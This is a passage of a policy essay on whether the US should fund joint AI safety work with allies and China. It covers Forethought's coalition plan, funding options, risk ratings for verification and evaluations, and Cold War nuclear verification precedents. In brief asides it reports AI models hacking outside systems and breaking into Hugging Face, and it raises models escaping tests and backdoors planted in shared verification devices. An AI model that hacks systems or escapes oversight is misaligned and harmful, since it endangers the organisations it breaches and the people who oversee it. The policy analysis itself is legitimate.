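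The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop the AI, and members would ban frontier training anywhere else.

The United States would provide 52% of the investment and get 52% of the votes. The other eight founders would share 15%, and other investors and countries would hold the rest. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so Washington could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. The United States could block any decision.

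Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The American share of a run that size would be $520 billion, about 43,000 times the yearly budget of the institute proposed in 2021. A member of Congress who supports the institute has no particular reason to vote for the $520 billion.

The safety argument is that a single project with no close competitor could slow down at a dangerous moment, even for a few months, without losing its lead. Forethought also expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely than one government to misuse very powerful AI. The drawbacks it lists include bureaucracy, weaker security because more people have access, and the concentration of power in one developer.

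### A coalition without China

The most serious problem with allied work is that it leaves out China. A Chinese company could still release an untested model, and an allied agreement to slow down would restrain only the allies. Forethought accepts that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a UN-led project, and that this could lead to racing or conflict.

Supporters answer that a strong coalition can set terms that China later accepts. Under Forethought's plan, any country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade with the members. China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier.

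The model for allies-only funding is Intelsat, the satellite communications organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The United States held a majority of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that a shared project in a strategic technology can benefit both Washington and its allies. Rivals eventually joined too, China in 1977 and the Soviet Union in 1991, after it had set up a competing organization.

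But that took 13 and 27 years, and a rival gave up very little by joining Intelsat. It got telephone and television links and could keep its own satellites. China would have to give up its frontier developers in return for limited use of a system that Washington mostly controlled. Its best public models are only some months behind the American ones, so it has little reason to accept such terms now. If the coalition's lead became very large, China would have more reason to accept, but perhaps also more reason to steal the technology or threaten the data centers.

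The same answer is more convincing for testing methods. If Britain, Japan and the United States publish a good test for whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent, a Chinese developer that wants foreign customers may use it without any agreement between governments. That would make some Chinese products safer, though it would not slow the race.

### Whether allies can rely on Washington

Allies also have reason to doubt the United States because the June export letter made no exception for them. On June 25, while the Commerce Department's restrictions were still in force, Combs (2026) reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that a senior State Department official was promoting a shared international commitment on AI. A European minister could reasonably conclude that one department was inviting partners in while another could cut off their access overnight. Earlier cuts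 give allies another reason for doubt, since the foreign aid agency that was to pay the American share of the testing network's first research fund no longer exists.

Supporters of allied work propose making the commitment harder to break, either by treaty or by funding it for several years at once. Each would help somewhat. A treaty would outlast the officials who negotiated it, but presidents sometimes withdraw from international bodies, as Trump did from UNESCO in 2025. Congress can make money available for several years, but in 2025 the administration withheld $4.9 billion in foreign aid until the legal authority to spend it expired.

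An endowment is safer because the money leaves the Treasury at the start. At a 4% return, a fund of about $300 million would cover the $12.15 million a year that the commission wanted for its institute, and other members could pay part of it. The fund would need more money as costs rose. The US-Israel science foundation struggled with an endowment that the two governments had not increased since 1984.

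Forethought goes further and proposes physical guarantees. Half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the centers down, and the model's weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them. These measures would make it much harder for Washington to seize the project, but Congress seems unlikely to pay for most of a laboratory that foreign leaders could help shut down.

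For ordinary joint testing, access to models is a more pressing need than an endowment. Even with an endowment, British scientists would have needed an export license to test Anthropic's model in June. Congress could give named allied institutes a standing exemption from such license requirements. There is a precedent in arms exports, where a 2023 law led to an exemption for Australia and Britain from many American licenses.

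## The case against federal funding

Some opponents of federal funding think joint technical work on AI, especially with China, would leave the United States worse off even if it cost nothing. Others support the work but want companies, charities or other governments to pay for it.

### American leadership as the safeguard

The argument against coordination is that the world is safer when American companies build the best models. While they do, American officials can learn about a dangerous new ability first, and American banks and hospitals can use a model to repair their systems before an attacker has anything as good. Executive Order 14409 relies on this head start when it gives trusted partners early access. A country that is seven months ahead can also spend two months on extra testing and still be ahead. On this view, anything that shortens the lead, including well-meant international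 rules, makes the world less safe.

Kratsios, the White House science director, has often made this case abroad. In New Delhi, he argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and isolates poorer countries from the AI economy (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He gave nuclear power as a warning, saying it was "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades. But France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors while accepting international inspection, so inspection doesn't seem to be what held nuclear power back elsewhere.

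Members of Congress talk about the lead in similar terms. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, said the country must not let China "gain a technological edge" in AI. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said the leading nation would "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*).

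These remarks concerned the race in general, not joint testing. But if falling behind China is the largest danger, officials should judge every joint project first by its effect on the US lead, and many would not meet that standard.

But a lead in AI doesn't prevent accidents at the leading companies. The model that broke into Hugging Face was American, and companies under pressure to stay ahead have less time to find such problems. A safety policy based on the lead also works only while the lead lasts. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* summarizes a 2025 speech by Kratsios as a claim that the United States will lead the world in AI "in perpetuity", which is a big assumption for a safety policy.

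### Rules that might bind only one side

Kratsios, the American representative, told the UN Security Council in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the fixations that he said endanger progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* found that only the United States pushed back that week, and took Kratsios to be skeptical even of voluntary compacts.

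The position was much the same a year later. In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) reported that President Trump told the General Assembly that the people who now say AI will "kill us all" are the ones who had warned about global warming. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). He added that nobody should let international dialogue drift toward global governance, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

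The best reason for this hostility is that the same rules could constrain American companies more than Chinese ones. American companies face independent courts, reporters and employees who leak, so if one skipped a required international test, someone would probably expose it. A Chinese company could skip the test with official approval, and outsiders might never find out.

Mahmood, a witness before the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, put China's frontier models about seven months behind America's. Suppose a global body required a two-month review of every new model, and only American companies complied. The American lead in released models would fall to five months. If companies also waited for each review before training the next model, the delays would add up and leave a lead of only one month after three generations.

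American officials also worry about who would write the rules. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration complained of Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat Beijing's diplomacy on AI rules as part of its competition with the United States. China's support for international rules has limits, however. Shortly before the 2026 General Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States supported the call, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. A treaty among the countries that did support it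 would therefore have lacked the two that matter most.

Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg offers "innovation sovereignty" in place of common rules. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) describes this as partnerships among free-market economies that let each country contribute to new technology without rebuilding the whole supply chain at home. The offer suits countries that want to buy American systems, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know whether those systems are safe, or one that a foreign accident has already harmed. Axios (2025) also pointed to a disadvantage for Washington, which may be outside any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

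Nearly all of these official statements are about rules and governing bodies, and federal funding for technical work requires neither. Paying engineers to test a chip meter would not delay any model. In June, Helberg himself saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, although the administration had not decided how far to go. CAISI also remains in the international testing network.

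A better objection to funding is that the technology could be used for purposes its sponsors never intended. A working meter would make a cap on training enforceable, so a person who thinks a cap would be a disaster has a good reason not to help build the meter. No safeguard in a spending bill would fully answer this objection, because a later president could still repurpose the meter.

### The House report on Chinese open models

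On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, gave new support to the fear that China will cheat. Their staff had spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

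The chairmen compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. A model could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from.

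According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used "proxy networks and fraudulent accounts" to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. In a separate inquiry, the House Select Committee on China described sophisticated networks for smuggling restricted chips. These findings are evidence that Chinese companies will evade American restrictions, and Mahmood believes they often do so with official support. They are weaker evidence that Beijing would break an agreement it had signed, since China never accepted the American export rules or the companies' terms of service.

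The same House report weakens the case for relying on a lead. In September an American developer found that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had held back as too dangerous five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

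So software has to be repaired in the few months that the lead provides. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. Criminals can still rob a bank with last spring's technology, even if American companies have something better. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, adds that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground commercially to cheaper open ones.

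*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, describes the commercial problem as a choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The report does not oppose public spending. Its 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations have a heading on work with allies but none on work with China.

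They also call for systematic testing of Chinese models. As long as the weights are public, American testers can learn much about Chinese AI without negotiating or sharing anything in return. For now, this is a strong argument against paying for joint tests with China. It would be much weaker if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, and the chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to those models.

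### How the talks with China fit

The administration's conduct doesn't match its argument very well. In September, while Trump and Kratsios were rejecting global control of AI, Bessent was arranging an incident channel with China, and by November Trump was describing guardrails agreed with Xi. Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's public stance in September contrasted even with Xi's.

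Part of this is easy to reconcile. Talks between two governments create no international body, and either side can leave. The administration will also sign a text with many countries if it likes the contents. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that on September 2, G20 innovation ministers, including China's representatives, agreed on a statement supporting pro-innovation policy and workforce development.

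The claim that a rival will sign and cheat is harder to reconcile with the talks, because it applies directly to a deal with China alone. The risk of cheating is a serious objection to limits on development that nobody can check, but a much weaker one to an incident channel or a shared testing method. If China agreed to report serious AI incidents and then hid one, the United States would be roughly where it was before the agreement. But if both countries agreed to stop training larger models and China secretly continued, the United States would lose ground it might never recover.

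### Coordination without federal money

Someone can reject all of those arguments and still oppose federal funding. Federal programs are slow to start and easy to cancel. The recent turmoil at CAISI would worry any foreign partner, as would the June export letter, which kept two American models offline for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

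Scientists also have to think about how officials will react to their findings. In September Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", wrote of the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and singled out Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A laboratory that depended on a federal grant might be more hesitant to publish a result that contradicted the President than a laboratory with a British grant or a private donor.

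Companies have already paid for some shared work. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several charitable donors, announced an AI Safety Fund that began with more than $10 million for independent researchers. Their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, later took over running it. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information with one another about weaknesses and threats in their systems. This arrangement is a private version of an incident channel, though it has no Chinese members.

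The safety fund was very small relative to the industry behind it. Kratsios said in February that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, they spend $10 million about every eight minutes. The companies can afford to give far more, but nobody can make them contribute more.

Charities have funded AI safety work faster than the federal government, and with more money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals on technical AI safety in February 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. CAISI would take four years to receive that much at its current budget.

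Britain has shown that another government can fund work across borders. Its AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including a contribution from OpenAI, and had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries. Taxpayers still fund this work, though they are British rather than American, and Britain chooses which problems to study.

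### Scientists who talk when governments don't

Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts are probably the best evidence for leaving technical coordination to private groups. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began meeting on AI and national security in 2019, years before the two governments held talks on AI. The Financial Times reported that experts from OpenAI and Anthropic met privately with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2023.

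The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Between those two meetings, the US and Chinese governments held no dedicated AI talks.

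Private money has paid for verification before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and that summer American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the Reagan administration was skeptical of a test ban. They showed that Soviet authorities would accept foreign monitoring equipment deep inside the country, which many in Washington had doubted.

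But the Soviet Union had paused its testing when the seismologists arrived, and after it resumed in 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its tests. Scientists first measured actual explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, when the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment. The private project opened the way for that experiment, but the key measurements required the governments' participation.

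### What private money can't buy

The same limits would apply to AI. A charity can pay for a chip meter, but it can't give the engineers classified information about how a foreign intelligence service might defeat the meter. It can enter a Chinese data center only with permission from the owner and the Chinese authorities, who can withdraw it at any time. It can't commit either country to anything. The Logan Act of 1799 also forbids private Americans to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, although no court has ever convicted anyone under it.

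Private funding would protect a project from federal budget cuts, but the project would still depend on Washington. If a foundation paid for the meter test with Qinghe, the engineers would still need export licenses and visas, and an administration that disliked the project could stop it by refusing to issue them.

Another problem with company funding is that companies would be paying to check themselves, an arrangement the White House accord largely relies on. On the day they signed it, Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A warning from a team that OpenAI paid for would have gone to the same executives. A joint fund puts some distance between a company and its examiner, but the examiner still needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

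Charitable money is more independent, though less so than it looks. Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors to the companies' safety fund, also led Anthropic's first large investment round. That doesn't make the research wrong, but a Chinese official or a skeptical senator could dismiss an inconvenient result as the work of an interested party. Government money has its own bias, as CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House suggests. The most credible program would probably draw on several sources with different interests.

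The companies don't claim they can do this alone. At the Security Council in September, where Amodei also spoke, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for international standards for measuring AI capabilities and for secure channels linking governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took the executives to be admitting that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". At one of the unofficial scientific dialogues, in Venice, participants called on states, as well as companies and philanthropists, to finance research on verification.

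That leaves private and foreign funders with much of the early work, including open research, prototypes and first meetings with Chinese scientists. The case for keeping federal money out is strong for this work but weak for classified testing or inspections, where the government has to take part whoever pays.

### Spending on resilience instead

Some of the money might do more good if it went to societal resilience instead of joint tests or verification. Resilience is the ability of hospitals, banks, utilities and other institutions to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on changes in the models. If they are right,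 there is still time to strengthen those institutions.

With $20 million, Congress could fund prototypes of a chip meter, which would be useful only if China and the United States later made a deal. It could instead put a hundred security specialists into rural hospitals for a year, at $200,000 each. The specialists would help against attackers using a Chinese model, an American model or a stolen password, and their work would not require China's agreement. After the break-ins at the South Korean banks, they are an attractive use of the money.

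Resilience works best against many small or medium-sized harms, where people can learn from one attack before the next. Better hospital software will do little to reassure someone who expects AI systems to escape human control within a few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about where the money should go stems from different judgments about whether it will.

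Their argument also does not favor leaving private firms to pay. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. If he is right, resilience requires public money or binding rules at home, and the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws would be an obvious place to begin.

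Some of this spending would be international anyway. A hospital in Ohio may depend on software that volunteers in Germany and Brazil maintain, and when they fix a flaw, all users benefit. A budget focused on resilience would therefore still fund incident channels and joint testing of dangerous cyber abilities, but would give verification devices low priority.

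## Would a joint effort give China more than it gives the United States?

Supporters and opponents of funding technical work with China mostly agree that American companies are ahead, but they disagree about how much of that lead a joint project would give away. The answer depends heavily on the project. A shared definition of an AI incident would not help a Chinese developer build better models, while a joint test of how well models can hack might teach it a good deal.

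Bucknall and colleagues made a careful attempt to sort the safer projects from the riskier ones. They describe four risks that a country takes when it does AI safety research with a rival:

- The work could advance what AI can do everywhere, including dangerous things.
- It could improve the rival's AI more than the country's own, which matters most to whichever country is ahead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To judge whether a model could black out a city, for example, testers may need to know how the city's power grid is protected.
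- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
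| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

### Why verification and protocols come out best

Verification is a good candidate for joint work because it confirms a claim that somebody has already made. If an American company declares how much compute a training run used, Chinese inspectors can check the figure with a meter without learning how to train a better model. The two sides can also agree beforehand on what a device may reveal. Members of the Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights over one another's territory by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution.

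Most of the risk comes from building and installing the device. Engineers who design a chip meter together may need to know a lot about the chip, and inspectors who enter a data center will see its security systems. A rival could also plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance years later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. They add that some proposed devices would not require detailed knowledge of the chip.

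Protocols are written procedures for tasks such as reporting accidents or protecting model weights. They score lowest on every risk because they mostly record what both sides already know and so can't leak much. For the same reason, they may not make anyone much safer. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often push for standards that favor their own products. Chinese authorities have sometimes imposed standards from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, on foreign companies in China, but the paper treats such abuse as the exception.

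Evaluations are riskier because a good tester tries to get a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A test also gives developers a target, so a good test of a model's ability to attack power grids would be very useful to a government that wanted such a model. Rivals could more safely work together on tests for false or biased answers.

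Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, poses a simpler version of the same problem, because people can also use the computers to train a harmful model.

These ratings are judgments that the paper's 22 authors made area by area, using published work and historical examples. They did not observe a joint project or measure what leaked from one, and they don't claim that their list of risks is complete. None of them lists a Chinese employer. Two work for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists had already called for work on verification.

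The ratings also don't separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be. A hidden flaw in a device that checks compliance with a treaty might be unlikely, but it could let one side cheat for years. "Minimal to moderate" seems low for that risk in a finished device, though it is more reasonable for an early prototype that nobody relies on yet.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap vary with the measure. In April 2026, Mahmood put it at about seven months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months.

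Comparisons of test scores make the gap look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a finding by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in good news, put the gap at around 3% in October.

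These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because percentage gaps shrink as models approach the top of a test. If an American model scores 97 out of 100 and a Chinese one scores 94, the gap is about 3%, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes and may need many months to catch up. The gap also differs by skill. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped the global ranking in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely on its own, though Chinese models still trailed overall. In hacking, the House committee chairmen's report in November suggested a lag of about five months.

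For joint research, the reasons for the American lead matter more than its exact size. Ahmed says Chinese developers are under pressure from export controls, domestic chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). Bloomberg Intelligence also stresses the Americans' plentiful supply of chips. A joint safety project would put little of the lead at risk if the lead rests mainly on hardware, but more if it rests on training methods that an engineer could explain in conversation.

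Chinese developers already learn a lot without any joint project. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design behind nearly all large language models. American and British researchers published the main early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. In 2023, a team at Peking University published its own version, Safe RLHF.

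American researchers also learn from work done in China. In 2015 Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much larger models. In 2025 DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model, and American researchers quickly studied it.

But papers don't include everything. In the early 1980s, Los Alamos scientists used Soviet publications to copy a device that produces very strong magnetic fields with explosives. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), Max Fowler recalled that the copy worked better than the Soviet description in one respect but worse in the respect that interested him most. People who work together pass on the small adjustments that papers leave out, which is a good reason to worry about shared laboratories even in a field where most results are public.

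### The two explosions of 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of two nuclear tests in 1988. On August 17, Soviet nuclear scientists sat in a control room in Nevada while American scientists set off a nuclear bomb underground. Four weeks later, American scientists watched a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to check the limit. Each had accused the other of cheating, and about 160 complaints were on file in Geneva. The Soviets preferred seismic instruments. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. Scientists estimate the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave moves along the cable.

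The scientists came from the laboratories that designed each country's nuclear weapons. They shared rock samples, models of how shocks travel through rock, and readings from both explosions. In July they compared their first rock measurements, which agreed. The cable readings from each explosion also matched well. The Soviet side let an American team bring its own rig to Semipalatinsk to drill the hole it needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

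Both sides kept their bomb designs secret. A cable near a bomb can pick up signals that reveal how the bomb works, so the two governments had limited what the visitors' instruments could record. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, nonetheless shipped two recording instruments to Nevada that exceeded the limit and could have captured classified information. Don Eilers, one of the American scientists, thought Mikhailov had done it to show off Soviet technology. Later the two teams designed devices that kept classified signals off the cables.

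The visitors also learned things that weren't part of the plan. The Soviets were impressed by an American drill bit ten feet across, because they could drill holes only three feet wide at their own site. The difference would have interested an intelligence officer, but it did little to help either country build a better bomb.

On the day of the second test, the White House said that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept routine use of the American method (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators did not finish the rules until 1990, and both countries ratified the treaty that year. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible.

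This is good evidence that rivals can check something very secret without giving it away. But most of the accounts come from participants, who were proud of the work and had little reason to look for leaks. Choosing a successful example can also mislead. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) examines two attempts that went worse. The Soviet Union refused President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights, and a pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 ended in 1961. In 1988 both leaders wanted a result, and the experiment would probably have failed otherwise.

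### The laboratories after the Cold War

The same scientists kept working together after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. By late 1993 a Russian explosive generator had arrived at Los Alamos by FedEx for a joint physics experiment, according to CISAC's *When science brought Americans and Russians together*.

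The more urgent work concerned loose nuclear material. Russia had more than 1,000 tons of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium at hundreds of sites, where guards often went unpaid. From 1994, Americans helped Russian institutes secure and keep count of the material. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos when the program began, describes hundreds of American specialists working alongside Russian colleagues over 17 years in *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy* (2011).

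A separate agreement covered the safety of the weapons themselves. It took effect in 1995 and led to more than 100 joint projects, according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, which Hecker co-wrote. The two sides discussed accidents, wildfires near nuclear sites, and what to do when workers stop following rules. They worked with unclassified information, some of it sensitive.

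The Americans once explained how they used an industrial solvent to remove explosives stuck to metal weapon parts, and a Russian participant told them they had just given the Russians a gift. One of Russia's nuclear safety experts said the exchanges later led the country to adopt new safety regulations. The Americans also learned better ways to take warheads apart, and both sides benefited from the work on wildfires, which have threatened Los Alamos more than once.

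The governments let the agreement lapse in 2005. Washington had added legal and bureaucratic restrictions and was emphasizing arms control over safety, while Moscow was less and less willing to have Americans at its nuclear sites. Russia was also no longer desperate for money. CISAC blames the governments for the end of the work and does not mention a leak.

A smaller program offers opponents of work with China a closer precedent. In 1994 Hecker visited Chinese nuclear laboratories and arranged for Chinese weapons officials to see Los Alamos. The Chinese scientists proposed a wide range of topics, but the Americans chose to start slowly, with the protection of nuclear material, because China's weapons program was less advanced and its scientists, as Hecker put it, "could learn much more" than the Russians could. In 1998 the two sides held a joint demonstration at a civilian site in Beijing.

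The next year a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese spies had penetrated the American weapons laboratories for decades, and all the cooperation ended. Meaningful contact did not resume until 2004. Hecker considers the accusations against the laboratories unjust, though he had started the program and had a reputation to defend. The best-known theft the committee alleged, of information on the W-88 warhead, dated from before the 1994 visits, so the joint work didn't cause it, but suspicion was enough to end the cooperation. An AI program with China could similarly collapse after a spying scandal at an unrelated company.

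The exchanges also show why it is hard to say which country gains more. Chinese scientists could learn techniques from the Americans, while the Americans, who had known very little about China's nuclear laboratories, could see how those laboratories worked. In AI, the United States has less to learn about Chinese laboratories because Chinese companies publish many of their models. But published weights don't show how a company guards its best systems or what its staff do when a model escapes a test.

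### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

The weapon locks that American officials shared with the Soviet Union in the 1960s are the closest nuclear equivalent to an AI safety technique. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration debated sharing the technology with Pakistan but decided against it, according to a New York Times report described in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007).

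The Times report cited legal restrictions as one reason. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch that let Washington disable their weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, disagreed with the decision and argued that every country with nuclear weapons should get help with the locks. A lock on a rival's bomb lowers the chance of an accident that could start a war, and it doesn't make the bomb more powerful.

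The United States instead helped Pakistan with other security equipment, such as night-vision goggles. Chinese officials could be suspicious of an American chip meter for the same reason, and Americans of a Chinese one.

### Why AI is different

In the 1988 joint nuclear tests, the American and Soviet governments owned the bombs and the test sites, and could tell their scientists what to share. American AI companies own their models, and much of what a joint test might expose would be their trade secrets. They might refuse to take part even if the President wanted them to. They also compete with each other, so OpenAI might worry as much about Google learning its methods as about Beijing learning them. Chinese developers are mostly private too, but a 2017 law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An American company therefore has to assume that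 anything it tells a Chinese partner could reach the Chinese government.

The overlap between safety and performance is a bigger problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model much more useful. A better way to make AI agents follow instructions would help an army as much as a hospital. The nuclear examples lacked this overlap, since a lock doesn't add to a weapon's power and the cable in Nevada measured an explosion without improving the bomb.

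Small secrets are also easier to copy in AI than in nuclear weapons. A Chinese engineer who saw an American warhead would still need years of work and scarce materials to copy it, but a good prompting technique may fit in one sentence, and another developer could use it the same afternoon.

These differences weaken the comparison most for joint research on training and control, and less for verification. Like the cable, a meter that counts operations measures one agreed quantity, and engineers can try to block all other information. The comparison is less useful for judging tests of dangerous abilities, which have no close equivalent in the nuclear programs because neither side let the other examine its weapons.

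### Whether China would take part

Chinese leaders have supported international work on AI in general terms for several years. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to test and assess risks. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies, which was plainly a complaint about American policy. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks and that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response. In 2026 he repeated the call for human control at the two summits with Trump.

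China has AI safety institutions, but no exact equivalent of CAISI. In February 2025, several universities, laboratories and state research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing groups, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is unclear which member could commit the government to anything. A committee that writes national standards has also published a safety framework that lists loss of human control among the risks.

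Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of American companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite safety commitments that a state-backed research academy organized and 17 companies signed in the first round. Zhipu also signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but it missed the February 2025 deadline, as did some Western signatories.

In China, companies have to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, though officials have paid most attention to political content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American who asks about safety tests might get a sincere answer about censorship.

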